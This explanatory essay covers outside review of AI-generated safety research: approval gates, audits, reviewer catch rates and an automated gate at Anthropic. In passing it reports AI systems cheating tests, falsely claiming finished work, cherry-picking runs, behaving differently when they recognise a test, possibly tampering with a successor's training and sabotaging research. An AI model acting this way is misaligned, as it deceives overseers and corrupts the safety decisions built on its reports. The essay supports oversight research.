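# Prior approval or retrospective audit: how outsiders can review AI-generated safety research

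## AI-generated safety research and the points at which outsiders can review it

AI-generated safety research is research on AI safety done mostly by AI agents. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that can write code, run experiments and respond to the results without a person directing each step. Agents study the same questions as human safety researchers, such as whether a model deceives its users or whether a change in training makes it more honest. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, use the answers to decide how to train their next model and whether to release it.

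Developers' own staff are struggling to keep up with checking those answers. Human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Outside reviewers, meaning people or bodies that the developer does not employ, could do part of the checking. It is harder to decide whether they should review research while agents are still producing it, before the developer uses it, or after the developer has acted on it.

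### What counts as a result

A *result* is one finished piece of AI-generated safety research that someone could act on.

AI-generated safety research may produce an evaluation, a test of what a model does or can do. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes "alignment auditing" agents at Anthropic that try, with many limitations, to design evaluations, attack models to expose their weaknesses and run open-ended investigations of new models. A finished evaluation consists of scenarios, the code that runs them and a rule for scoring what the model does. The developer uses it by testing new models and trusting the scores.

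A result may also be a training method, meaning a change to the data, rewards or procedure that should make the trained model safer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) counts such work among the early tasks for research agents. The agents try to improve a model's score on some measure of alignment (roughly, how far the model pursues what its developers intend), as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did.

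The remaining kind is a finding that a developer cites in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, an agent might report that a detector reading a model's internal activity picks up most staged lies. Once a safety case uses that finding as a premise, the decision to deploy may rest on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect early assessments of this kind to combine evidence about the model's internals with a large number of experiments showing good behaviour in many settings. They expect people to assemble the argument at first, and agents to gradually take that over too.

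Results are harder to count than the definition suggests. Bodkin and colleagues use a similar unit, the "contribution", which is a piece of work that a person or team is accountable for and that changes what the organisation makes or believes. One contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. The unit matters because a developer that bundles ten findings into one report can improve its review statistics without anyone reviewing more.

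### From proposal to release

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes that a model will deceive less if its training data includes examples of a model admitting mistakes. The agent writes the code, trains two small models, one with the new data and one without, and tests both for deception. It reports a deception rate of 8% without the new data and 2% with it. A staff member reads the report, and the team adds the data to the next large training run. The company uses the finished model internally to write code and do research, then releases it to the public a few months later.

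Suppose the report is wrong. The agent stored its test in a file called scheming_test.py, and the models under test could see the name. (A model schemes if it covertly pursues a hidden objective.) The new data had made the second model better at recognizing tests, but no more honest when it wasn't being tested. Bowkis and colleagues give this file name as an example of a mistake that an agent might make but a human researcher probably would not. It is a *serious error*, meaning that correcting it would change the result's conclusion.

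Outsiders can review AI-generated safety research at three points. Under *prior approval*, also called a gate, a result may not inform training or deployment until a reviewer has approved it. In *concurrent review*, outsiders follow the research while agents and staff are doing it. In a *retrospective audit*, reviewers check results, usually a sample, after the developer is already free to use them.

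The table places these on the path. Its first half condenses a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses to sort its agents' work: decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate. Its second half uses three of the points at which a developer has to approve going further, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

| Stage | The invented method | Outside review at this stage |
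|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent states its idea and how it will test it | Prior approval of the plan; concurrent review begins |
| Experiment | The agent writes the code, trains two small models and tests them | Concurrent review |
| Report | The agent claims a fall from 8% to 2% | Prior approval of the finding, or of its use in training |
| Large training run | The developer uses the method for the first time | Retrospective audit becomes possible |
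| Internal use | The model writes code and does research for the company | Prior approval of internal use; audit of the training decision |
| Public release | Customers get the model | Prior approval of release; audit of everything earlier |

People still do most of the high-level research planning at OpenAI. Such planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote in 2026, and the company says that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

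Whether a review counts as prior depends on the use in question. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. For the invented method, such a test would be prior approval of the release and a retrospective audit of everything else, since the training run would be over and the company would have been using the model internally for months. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, worries that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor's training during those months.

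METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reviewed AI systems already in use, rather than a single training method. The evaluation nonprofit assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR did not set out to certify the individual pieces of safety research behind those systems.

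Concurrent review has the advantage that reviewers can still see the choices behind a result. Bowkis and colleagues note that even an apparently mechanical job such as automated attack testing involves choices about which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the outcome. The published report reduces those choices to a number. Someone with only the report sees "2%", whereas someone with access to the working files might have noticed the file name. However, a concurrent reviewer who sees a problem may not have the power to stop the work.

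### Approving a plan, a finding or a use

A reviewer who approves a *plan* agrees that the experiment would answer the question if the agent carried it out as described. This review takes fairly little effort and happens before anyone has used much computing power. It would not have helped here, because "Train two models and compare their rates of deception" is a reasonable plan and the mistake was introduced in the code.

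Approving a *finding* means agreeing that the evidence supports the conclusion. The reviewer needs the code and data, and probably has to rerun the experiment if the finding is important. Most people picture this kind of review when they hear that someone has reviewed research.

To approve a *use* of a finding, a reviewer must judge whether the finding is strong enough to support that use. A drop in deception in two small models may be ample reason to try the method in a slightly larger experiment, but it is very weak support for a public claim that a far larger model is honest. A reviewer who approves "the result" without naming a use therefore gives the developer a lot of freedom in how to use it.

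Checking findings one at a time, however carefully, also can't catch errors in how they are combined, which Bowkis and colleagues distinguish from errors within a single output. For example, a safety case might cite ten findings, each correct within its stated uncertainty, that all rely on the same test of deception. Someone who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be much too confident, because a weakness in the test would undermine all ten. A reviewer could correctly approve every finding and the safety case would still be wrong. To catch the error, someone has to review how the safety case uses the findings in its whole argument.

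Bodkin and colleagues propose a gate that applies when a contribution is used. Independent auditors select a contribution and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, the company pauses both the contribution's development and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the gap in their understanding. The auditors grade human understanding, so a pass is weaker than approval of the finding. A team can understand its experiment thoroughly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

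Any rule that requires approval before a result is used also requires a record of which decisions depend on which results. A result is *decision-critical* if a training or deployment decision depends on it, meaning that the decision would change if the result were wrong. A finding that nobody acts on is not decision-critical, even if it has serious errors. The invented training method becomes decision-critical as soon as the team relies on it for the large run.

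### How review fails, and how to measure it

When a reviewer passes a flawed result, the developer acts on the error with more confidence than it would have had without a review. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is especially dangerous in alignment research. In most fields, later experiments or experience eventually expose a mistake, and the field recovers. But an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error, and the first evidence of the error could be a catastrophe.

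The opposite failure is to hold back a sound result, either by rejecting it or by not getting round to reviewing it. This is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks. A reviewer judged only by the flawed results they let through can even have a perfect record by approving nothing. But if the invented method had worked, the developer would have been training models without it for as long as it sat in the queue.

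Three quantities describe how well a review does against flawed results:

- The *catch rate* is the share of serious errors that a review finds among the results it examines.
- *Coverage* is the share of all results that reviewers examine.
- The *exposure window* is the time between the first use of a flawed result and its withdrawal.

A catch rate says little without the coverage beside it. Reviewers who find nine errors in ten, but look at one result in a hundred, leave nearly everything in place. If they choose results at random, the share of all serious errors that they can expect to find is

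coverage × catch rate,

which in that case comes to 0.01 × 0.9, or just under 1%.

For the invented method, the exposure window opens on the day the large training run starts to use the new data. It stays open after somebody spots the file name, because the developer still has to withdraw the method. By then the error is in a trained model, so a real fix may require retraining. A gate that catches the error keeps the window at zero, because the developer never uses the result. Otherwise, the window opens as it would have without a gate.

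*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, developers would look back over known defects and record how often they occur and how long each took to discover, sorted by severity. Time to discovery is shorter than the exposure window when repair takes time. Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures lag behind events and set no threshold at which a developer must stop.

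### Automation and outside approval in late 2026

All the figures on how much research AI now does at these companies are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's statement that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and that AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of it. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Anthropic reported full autonomy in none of the areas it measured. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. OpenAI reported that its research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August,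 and that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures cover all types of research. The closest figure for safety is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, and about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research.

As of the end of November 2026, the public record shows no outside body that approves individual safety results at a frontier developer before the developer uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI both took in embedded evaluators that autumn, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access to its staff, systems and records. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is developing differ in what they may see and publish, not in any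 power to hold a result back. The closest case to prior approval may be a six-week pilot at OpenAI in which the research group Transluce reviews the company's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent insights to the company and the public, which are advice rather than approval. These two companies or others could have arrangements they have not announced.

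### A running example

There is no real approval gate to observe, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer's agents produce 200 results a week, 10 of which contain a serious error. Outside reviewers can examine 40 results a week, and they catch 60% of the serious errors in the results they examine. The numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates for any actual company.

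The reviewers check 40 of the 200 results, or 20%. If they choose at random, they can expect to review 2 of the 10 flawed results and catch 1.2 of them in an average week, which is 12% of the serious errors. Of the 8.8 they miss, 0.8 are among the results they reviewed and 8 are among the 160 that nobody outside the company opened.

Real errors would probably come in clusters, although the sums are based on every week being alike and every error being independent. Agents that share the same weights and training data tend to share mistakes, so a developer might go a month with few flawed results and then find the same badly named test file in thirty results.

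## How many errors a review catches

A reviewer's approval shows only that the reviewer looked for serious errors and found none. How reassuring that is depends on the catch rate.

Suppose the outside reviewers in the running example hire enough people to examine all 200 results a week, which raises coverage to 100%. With a catch rate of 60%, they find 6 of the 10 flawed results and approve the other 4. They miss those 4 whether they review the results before or after the developer uses them. Timing affects what the developer can still do about an error once someone has noticed it. It helps reviewers notice more errors only if it also gives them more to look at, for example by letting them watch agents build the experiment.

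A short calculation gives the value of an approval. If a share *p* of results is seriously wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the chance that an approved result is wrong is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p),

assuming that reviewers approve every sound result. In the example *p* is 5%, and approval lowers the chance of a serious error to about 2.1%. A catch rate of 30% would leave it at 3.6%, and one of 90% would bring it down to 0.5%. These numbers look small until a safety case combines several findings. With ten approved findings at 2.1% each, the chance that at least one is seriously wrong is about 19%, if the errors are independent.

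### What human referees catch

Some of the clearest measurements of human reviewers come from a 2008 study of referees at the BMJ, a medical journal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 referees to one of two kinds of training or to a control group, and tested them on three papers with nine major errors in each. The referees reported an average of 2.58 errors (29%) on the first paper, before any training, 2.71 on the second and 3.0 on the third.

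The error referees noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. This is a problem for prior approval because the developer acts on the approvals, and in this trial the referees willing to approve a paper had noticed less of what was wrong with it.

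Training barely helped referees detect errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), one group attended a workshop and another received a self-taught package on what editors want and how to appraise a trial critically. A later paper concluded that short packages have only a slight effect on error detection. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors, while emails reminding them to use a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods.

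Referees don't seem to do better when the flaws are real. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

A paid outside reviewer of AI safety research, with more time and access to the code and data, should be able to catch more than 30% of errors, but we can't estimate how many more from the medical trials.

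### What AI reviewers catch

Several groups have recently tested AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems, including two commercial review tools. The models caught nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made harder ones, often by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. A catch rate therefore depends on how hard the planted errors are, as well as on the reviewer.

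Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used a language model to insert errors into papers from eight fields, from genomics to econometrics. The strongest system they tested was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on papers about AI, the subject closest to safety research.

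| Source | Reviewers | Planted errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | Medical referees | 9 major errors in each of three papers | 29% on the first paper, 33% on the third |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems | 100 in ten psychology papers | 30% to 71%; 93% for all systems together |
| Nguyen and colleagues | OpenAIReview with six models | Four types of error in 24 papers | 71.6% with the best model; 83.3% for all six together |
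| *To Err Is Human* | One AI checker | 90 mistakes | 60.0% |

The table doesn't show that AI systems are better reviewers than people, because the papers and errors differed and none of the catch rates includes a penalty for false alarms. The AI systems date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Using several models together helps, but much less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. The six models in OpenAIReview individually caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, all six together would have missed less than 1%, but they missed 16.7%. Some of the gap may come from faulty test items, since Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged that 2 weren't errors and 5 were ambiguous. Even so, a developer that runs six AI reviewers can't treat their reviews as six independent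 opinions.

In Litvak's test, seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were omissions. For example, he had removed from one paper the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, along with their preregistration details. Without that information, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Similarly, in safety research, an agent could run a deception test five times and report only the most favourable run, and every sentence of its report could still be true. The systems in this test were given only the finished paper, so access to the experiment logs might help an AI reviewer as much as a better model would.

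People and AI systems also notice different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of 70 machine learning papers. Human referees and AI systems both commented on about 7 of the same paragraphs per paper. The AI systems commented on another 15 that no referee had mentioned, mostly about technical details and whether the evidence supported the claims. The referees raised 9 concerns per paper that no AI system did, often about the paper's scope, motivation or novelty. These differences are a reason to use both, although a comment that only one side makes may be wrong.

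High catch rates come with a lot of comments. The best system in Litvak's test produced 512 on ten papers and cost about 30 cents a paper. At that rate, checking all 200 weekly results in the running example would cost about $60 and produce over 10,000 comments, and somebody would have to decide which ones matter. In *To Err Is Human*, people examined 316 possible mistakes that the AI checker had flagged in published papers. They confirmed 263 (83%) but considered only 86 substantive. False positives were the largest group of comments that OpenAIReview users voted down.

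### Expert review of AI-generated studies

People wrote the papers in these tests. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came closer to the present problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by asking experts to judge an agent's research. They chose two papers, not yet public, that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed. For each paper, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research question, six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if refereeing it for a conference.

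The reviewers rejected both studies, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rating their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. In the study on changed data, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The error is serious because the evidence shows only that these few signals failed.

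The study doesn't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the two papers contained. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of their objections were about originality, which matters to a conference but not to a developer who only wants to know whether a finding is correct. The study does suggest that people who know a question extremely well can recognise poor AI-generated research. These reviewers had spent months on the question, and a review this thorough takes days. Outside reviewers with 40 results to get through each week would have neither that familiarity nor that much time.

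Ordinary conference review is much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

The agents also had AI reviewers, with mixed results. A separate agent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, including the unjustified leap, but listed them among numerous minor ones. The research agents gave every criticism the same weight and mostly responded by adding caveats. One external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both research agents cited that verdict in their final reports. A developer that can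 choose its AI reviewer could also pick a lenient one and cite its verdict. It's unclear how good the stricter reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a program that rejected everything would have had the same record.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), people given full research records and 90 minutes could barely tell sound work from deliberately corrupted work.

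### Are errors in AI-generated research harder to see?

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute expect AI-generated alignment research to be harder to review than human research, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They give five reasons: agents learn to produce work that people approve of, they make unfamiliar mistakes, their results share assumptions and flaws, they produce a lot of research, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

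These reasons rest far more on argument than on measurement. The paper reports that on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures measure how often models misbehave on such tasks, not how often a reviewer would fail to notice. Bowkis and colleagues think many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and worry mostly about what happens as the tasks get harder to check.

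Developers train models partly on human judgements of their work. An agent learns to avoid obvious mistakes because they get low scores, but a mistake that the judge overlooks goes unpunished. The errors that survive training are therefore the ones that people tend to miss.

I find it useful to separate two versions of this argument, because they have different consequences.

Training may remove obvious errors and leave subtle ones alone. For example, if reviewers catch 70% of 80 obvious errors and 20% of 20 subtle ones, they catch 60 of the 100. If training then removes 60 of the obvious errors, reviewers catch 18 of the remaining 40, so the catch rate falls to 45%. But the number of missed errors also falls, from 40 to 22, so the research is better than before. It would be more worrying if training turned obvious errors into subtle ones, because the number of missed errors would then rise.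 Bowkis and colleagues think this could leave AI-generated research with more errors after review than human research has, but they don't show that it happens.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied offer little support for the worrying version. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when experiments failed, and a search of their logs and code found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. The experts easily saw that the papers were poor. However, a study like this can only report errors that somebody noticed.

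**Unfamiliar mistakes.** The main example is the test file whose name gave the test away. Bowkis and colleagues add a less obvious one. Models can sometimes identify a text's author from subtle clues, so a test's style might also give it away, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for that. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how common such mistakes are. Some should become easier to catch with time. For example, once reviewers know that file names can leak information, a simple script can check every result for the problem.

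A mistake that many research agents share is no harder to see in any one result, and a reviewer who finds it once knows where to look for it elsewhere. AI reviewers miss some of the same errors, but this is only indirect evidence that research agents share mistakes, because those reviewers check research rather than produce it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the pattern of shared errors can change suddenly, for instance if a new model learns to interfere with its own training and a whole group of findings had assumed that it couldn't.

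A large volume of results reduces coverage and also puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Bowkis and colleagues cite some evidence for this pressure from other fields, a 2012 review of research on automation bias, which is people's tendency to defer to automated advice. They also argue, though this is untested, that a safety case built on a very large number of results would contain dependencies too complicated for anyone to spot.

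Methods for aligning superintelligent systems might rely on concepts that humans don't have, which would leave reviewers unable to follow the arguments for them. This is a prediction, and there is no current evidence for or against it. The human experts found the agents' papers hard to read, and one called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", but a rewrite can fix bad prose. If an argument were beyond human understanding, reviewers wouldn't catch more errors with more time, and they would have no sound basis for approving it.

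### How reviewers lose skill when machines do the checking

Since AI reviewers are cheap and catch many errors, outside reviewers will probably rely on them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how this reliance could affect the outside reviewers' own abilities.

In the model, evidence about a possible error comes from basic checks that need no special training, from human skill, and from an automated checker. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime") measures how well all this evidence separates flawed work from sound work. In their numerical example,

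d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker,

where 0.25 is the contribution of the basic checks. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, they detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% at zero and approaches 100% as its input grows.

The organisation then chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing the cost against the harm from missed errors. Skill fades without practice. When the checker is strong, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so the organisation saves money by letting that skill fade. The table shows the simulated outcome when the checker fails after a long period of uninterrupted operation.

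| Checker's contribution | Human skill kept | Errors detected with checker | Just after it fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

d′² is 16.73 while the strongest checker works and 0.73 after it fails, which leaves the reviewers barely better than people with no relevant training. They recover because the organisation starts retraining at once, but retraining does not correct the results they approved in the meantime.

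The strongest checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. But its misses are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down, during which the organisation misses 41.3% of errors.

An organisation can guard against this by keeping more skill than it needs day to day. Gan and Gan give an example in which reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To keep their skill from falling below a minimum of 1 before then, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. Reviewers can also flag work more readily while the checker is down. If they accept wrongly flagging 20% of sound work instead of 5%, detection in the worst case rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. A gate would then hold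 back one sound result in five.

These results come from a model, and the evidence that people lose skill in this way comes from other professions. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or in doctors' effort could explain some of the drop. Gan and Gan say that such evidence doesn't establish the same effect for reviewers of AI research.

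Their calculation also assumes that people know when the checker has failed. The omissions that every system missed in Litvak's test are a worse case, because the AI reviewers would appear to be working normally. Nobody would think to call in a human reviewer, who might also be out of practice.

A review body can check for both problems by planting errors in results it has already verified, then measuring what its reviewers catch with and without AI help. Gan and Gan suggest errors such as a reversed sign, an unsuitable statistical test or a leak of test data into training. Language models can produce such errors in bulk, as they did for *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 papers paired with planted errors that invalidate the papers' key claims.

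In the running example, reviewers can't measure their catch rate from natural errors, because they see only about two a week and don't know which results contain them. If 4 of the 40 results they examine each week had planted errors, they would need 25 weeks to review 100 planted errors. A measured catch rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and it would apply only to the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

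## Requiring approval before results are used

Prior approval lets reviewers stop a serious error before the developer acts on it, but it also delays sound results. How many errors it catches and how long it delays sound results depend a lot on rules that look administrative, such as what the developer must hand over and what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline.

### Submission and completeness

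The developer submits a result and its intended use. For the invented training method, the result is a fall in deception from 8% to 2%, and the intended use is adding the new data to the next large training run.

The developer can hand over just the report, or all the working files too. A report is quick to read and exposes few trade secrets. The working files would reveal problems such as a badly named test file or an unreported run, if the logs cover every run, not just those behind the final numbers. However, the developer has to arrange secure access to them, and somebody has to spend hours reading them.

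A completeness check then establishes whether the reviewers have what they need, without judging whether the result is right. Journals have automated much of this work. According to the Alignment journal, an alignment research journal still being set up, the publisher Springer Nature ran a program on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025 to check for items such as data-availability statements. The Alignment journal plans to use a program that will at first only report problems to the editor. If the program proves accurate, the journal may send flagged papers straight back to their authors, who can resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing whatever was valid.

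Returning work automatically saves reviewers time, but false alarms create extra work for authors, so the journal considers automatic returns justified only if the flagged problems are consistently real and significant. False alarms create less work for an AI developer, because an agent can supply a missing log in minutes. But an agent can also write a plausible data statement in seconds, so the check for AI-generated research should run the code and compare its output with the report, rather than look for the right headings.

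### Examination, questions and replication

Someone other than the developer should assign the reviewer, since a developer could pick a lenient one. The review body also has to decide when to show human reviewers the comments from an AI reviewer. Showing them early saves time, but the Alignment journal expects to withhold them until reviewers have filed their own reports, to keep reviewers from anchoring on the AI's view.

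Adding an AI review doesn't necessarily change many decisions. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions an AI review with no score or recommendation. In a follow-up survey, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI had caught concerns that people would struggle to catch, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation.

Reviewers will usually have questions, which the agent or the developer's staff can answer. The agent is faster and can search its own logs, but it may produce a convincing justification for a choice it never thought about. Questioning the staff takes longer but reveals whether anyone at the company understands the experiment, which is the purpose of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

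For an important result, the reviewer may want to repeat the experiment. Rerunning the developer's code takes little work and confirms that the reported numbers came from it. In the invented case, a rerun would have repeated the error, because it would have used the same file name and produced the same 2%. A reviewer who wrote a new test from the description of the method would probably name the file differently, and would have a good chance of finding that the model was no more honest than before. Writing a new test takes much more work, and if the results differ, the reviewer won't immediately know whose test was wrong.

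### Decision, deadline and waiver

A gate with several reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose that each reviewer catches 60% of serious errors, as in the running example, and also wrongly refuses 10% of sound results. If three reviewers work independently, the outcomes are:

| Decision rule | Serious errors stopped | Sound results refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
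| Majority of three | 65% | 3% |
| Any of three can veto | 94% | 27% |

The veto stops far more errors but holds back more than a quarter of the good work. A majority vote barely improves on one reviewer at stopping errors, because two people who missed an error can overrule the one who found it. Discussion before the vote should help, since an error is often easy to recognise once someone points it out. A veto would work less well than the table suggests if reviewers share blind spots. With three reviewers per result, a team that can do 40 reviews a week would decide on only about 13 results.

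Developers will resubmit rejected work, and each resubmission should include the record of earlier submissions and reviews. If a developer keeps resubmitting a flawed result unchanged, and a new reviewer with a 60% chance of catching the flaw checks it each time, the chance that it has passed is 40% after one attempt, 64% after two and 78% after three.

Developers also need to know in advance what would earn approval. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that the US government's nominally voluntary testing programme had become a licensing regime for model releases, and that nobody, including the government, knew the requirements. It predicts that every request will be refused until a standard exists. This is one critic's view, and it concerns model releases rather than research, but reviewers of research could have the same problem, because refusing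 is the safest answer for a reviewer who fears blame and has no published criteria to apply.

The most important rule may be what happens when reviewers miss the deadline. Under *default approval*, the result counts as approved. This protects the developer from slow or obstructive reviewers, but in the running example 160 of the 200 weekly results would pass unread. Another option is to keep holding the result, but then reviewers lose nothing by delaying, and everyone is under pressure to grant exceptions. A third is to pass the decision to a named senior person, who must then approve or refuse the result openly.

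In August 2026, OpenAI began pausing activity by default in response to security alerts. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), when a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this works best when someone is on duty to respond. It would stop nearly all research if the queue for review were several weeks long.

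Some results will be too urgent to wait for approval, such as a fix for a released model that is already harming users. If the project's manager can waive the approval requirement, the person under most pressure to ship decides when to skip review. If only the outside reviewers can waive it, the developer may be unable to use an urgent result when they are unavailable. A reasonable compromise is to require the signature of a senior person who is not responsible for the project's schedule, limit each waiver to one use and a fixed period, and notify the reviewers the same day. They can then examine the result while the developer uses it.

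### Tying approval to a version

An approval has to identify what the reviewer approved. A common technique is to list the hashes of the code, the data and the report, along with the permitted use. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Without such a list, a developer could get approval for one dataset and train on a later one with the same name.

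The strictest rule is that any edit cancels the approval. This avoids disputes over which edits count, but human reviewers would have to approve the work again after every corrected typo. A looser rule would require new approval only for material changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are material. Even a change as small as renaming a file can be. In the invented case, renaming the test file would have removed the clue that made the model look honest. A practical compromise is for software to rerun the experiment after every edit and send the result back to a person if the numbers change.

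An approval can also go out of date even if nobody has changed the approved work. If reviewers later learn that models recognise a popular deception test, the review body needs to recheck every approval that relied on the test, and it can find those approvals only if it recorded which tests each one used.

### Approving the plan before the experiment

Some journals offer *registered reports*, which referees review twice. Before the researchers collect any data, referees examine the question, the methods and the planned analysis. If the plan is good, the journal commits to publishing the study even if the results are dull or unwelcome, provided the researchers follow the plan and their conclusions fit the evidence. Referees check both conditions after the experiment.

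This removes much of the incentive to run several analyses and report the most flattering one. Referees also judge the method without knowing whether they like the answer. For the invented training method, the approved plan might require the agent to train five pairs of models, report all of them, and recommend the new data only if deception falls by at least three percentage points on average. A reviewer could then see at once if the final report covered only one pair.

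The journal's promise to publish is harder to copy. Researchers accept the constraints in return for that promise, whereas a developer wants a method that works. A reviewer cannot promise to approve the use of a method whatever the experiment shows. They can promise only to apply the criteria in the plan and not add stricter ones afterwards.

Approving a plan also doesn't catch errors in how the plan is carried out, so an approval process that relies on it needs a second check of the code and the finding. Plan approval works better for an experiment that tests one clear hypothesis than for a search in which each attempt depends on the last. Agents do a lot of this kind of search, and having a person approve every step would slow them to that person's pace.

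### An automated gate at Anthropic

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows one way to gate such a search. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, and scores for all ten problems also improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

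Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. Each went through the same sequence:

1. The agent wrote a short paper describing the method, its motivation and its data, with no results.
2. An AI monitor read the code and checked it against three rules: no data distilled from the agent or another frontier model, no benchmark data, and no use of a larger model to generate data.
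3. A second monitor compared the paper with the code. It rejected the method if they differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to reproduce the run.
4. The system tied the approval to that exact code, so any edit required a new one.
5. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it. The evaluator refused any method without an approval.
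6. The system published the score with the original paper, which it had frozen before anyone saw a result.
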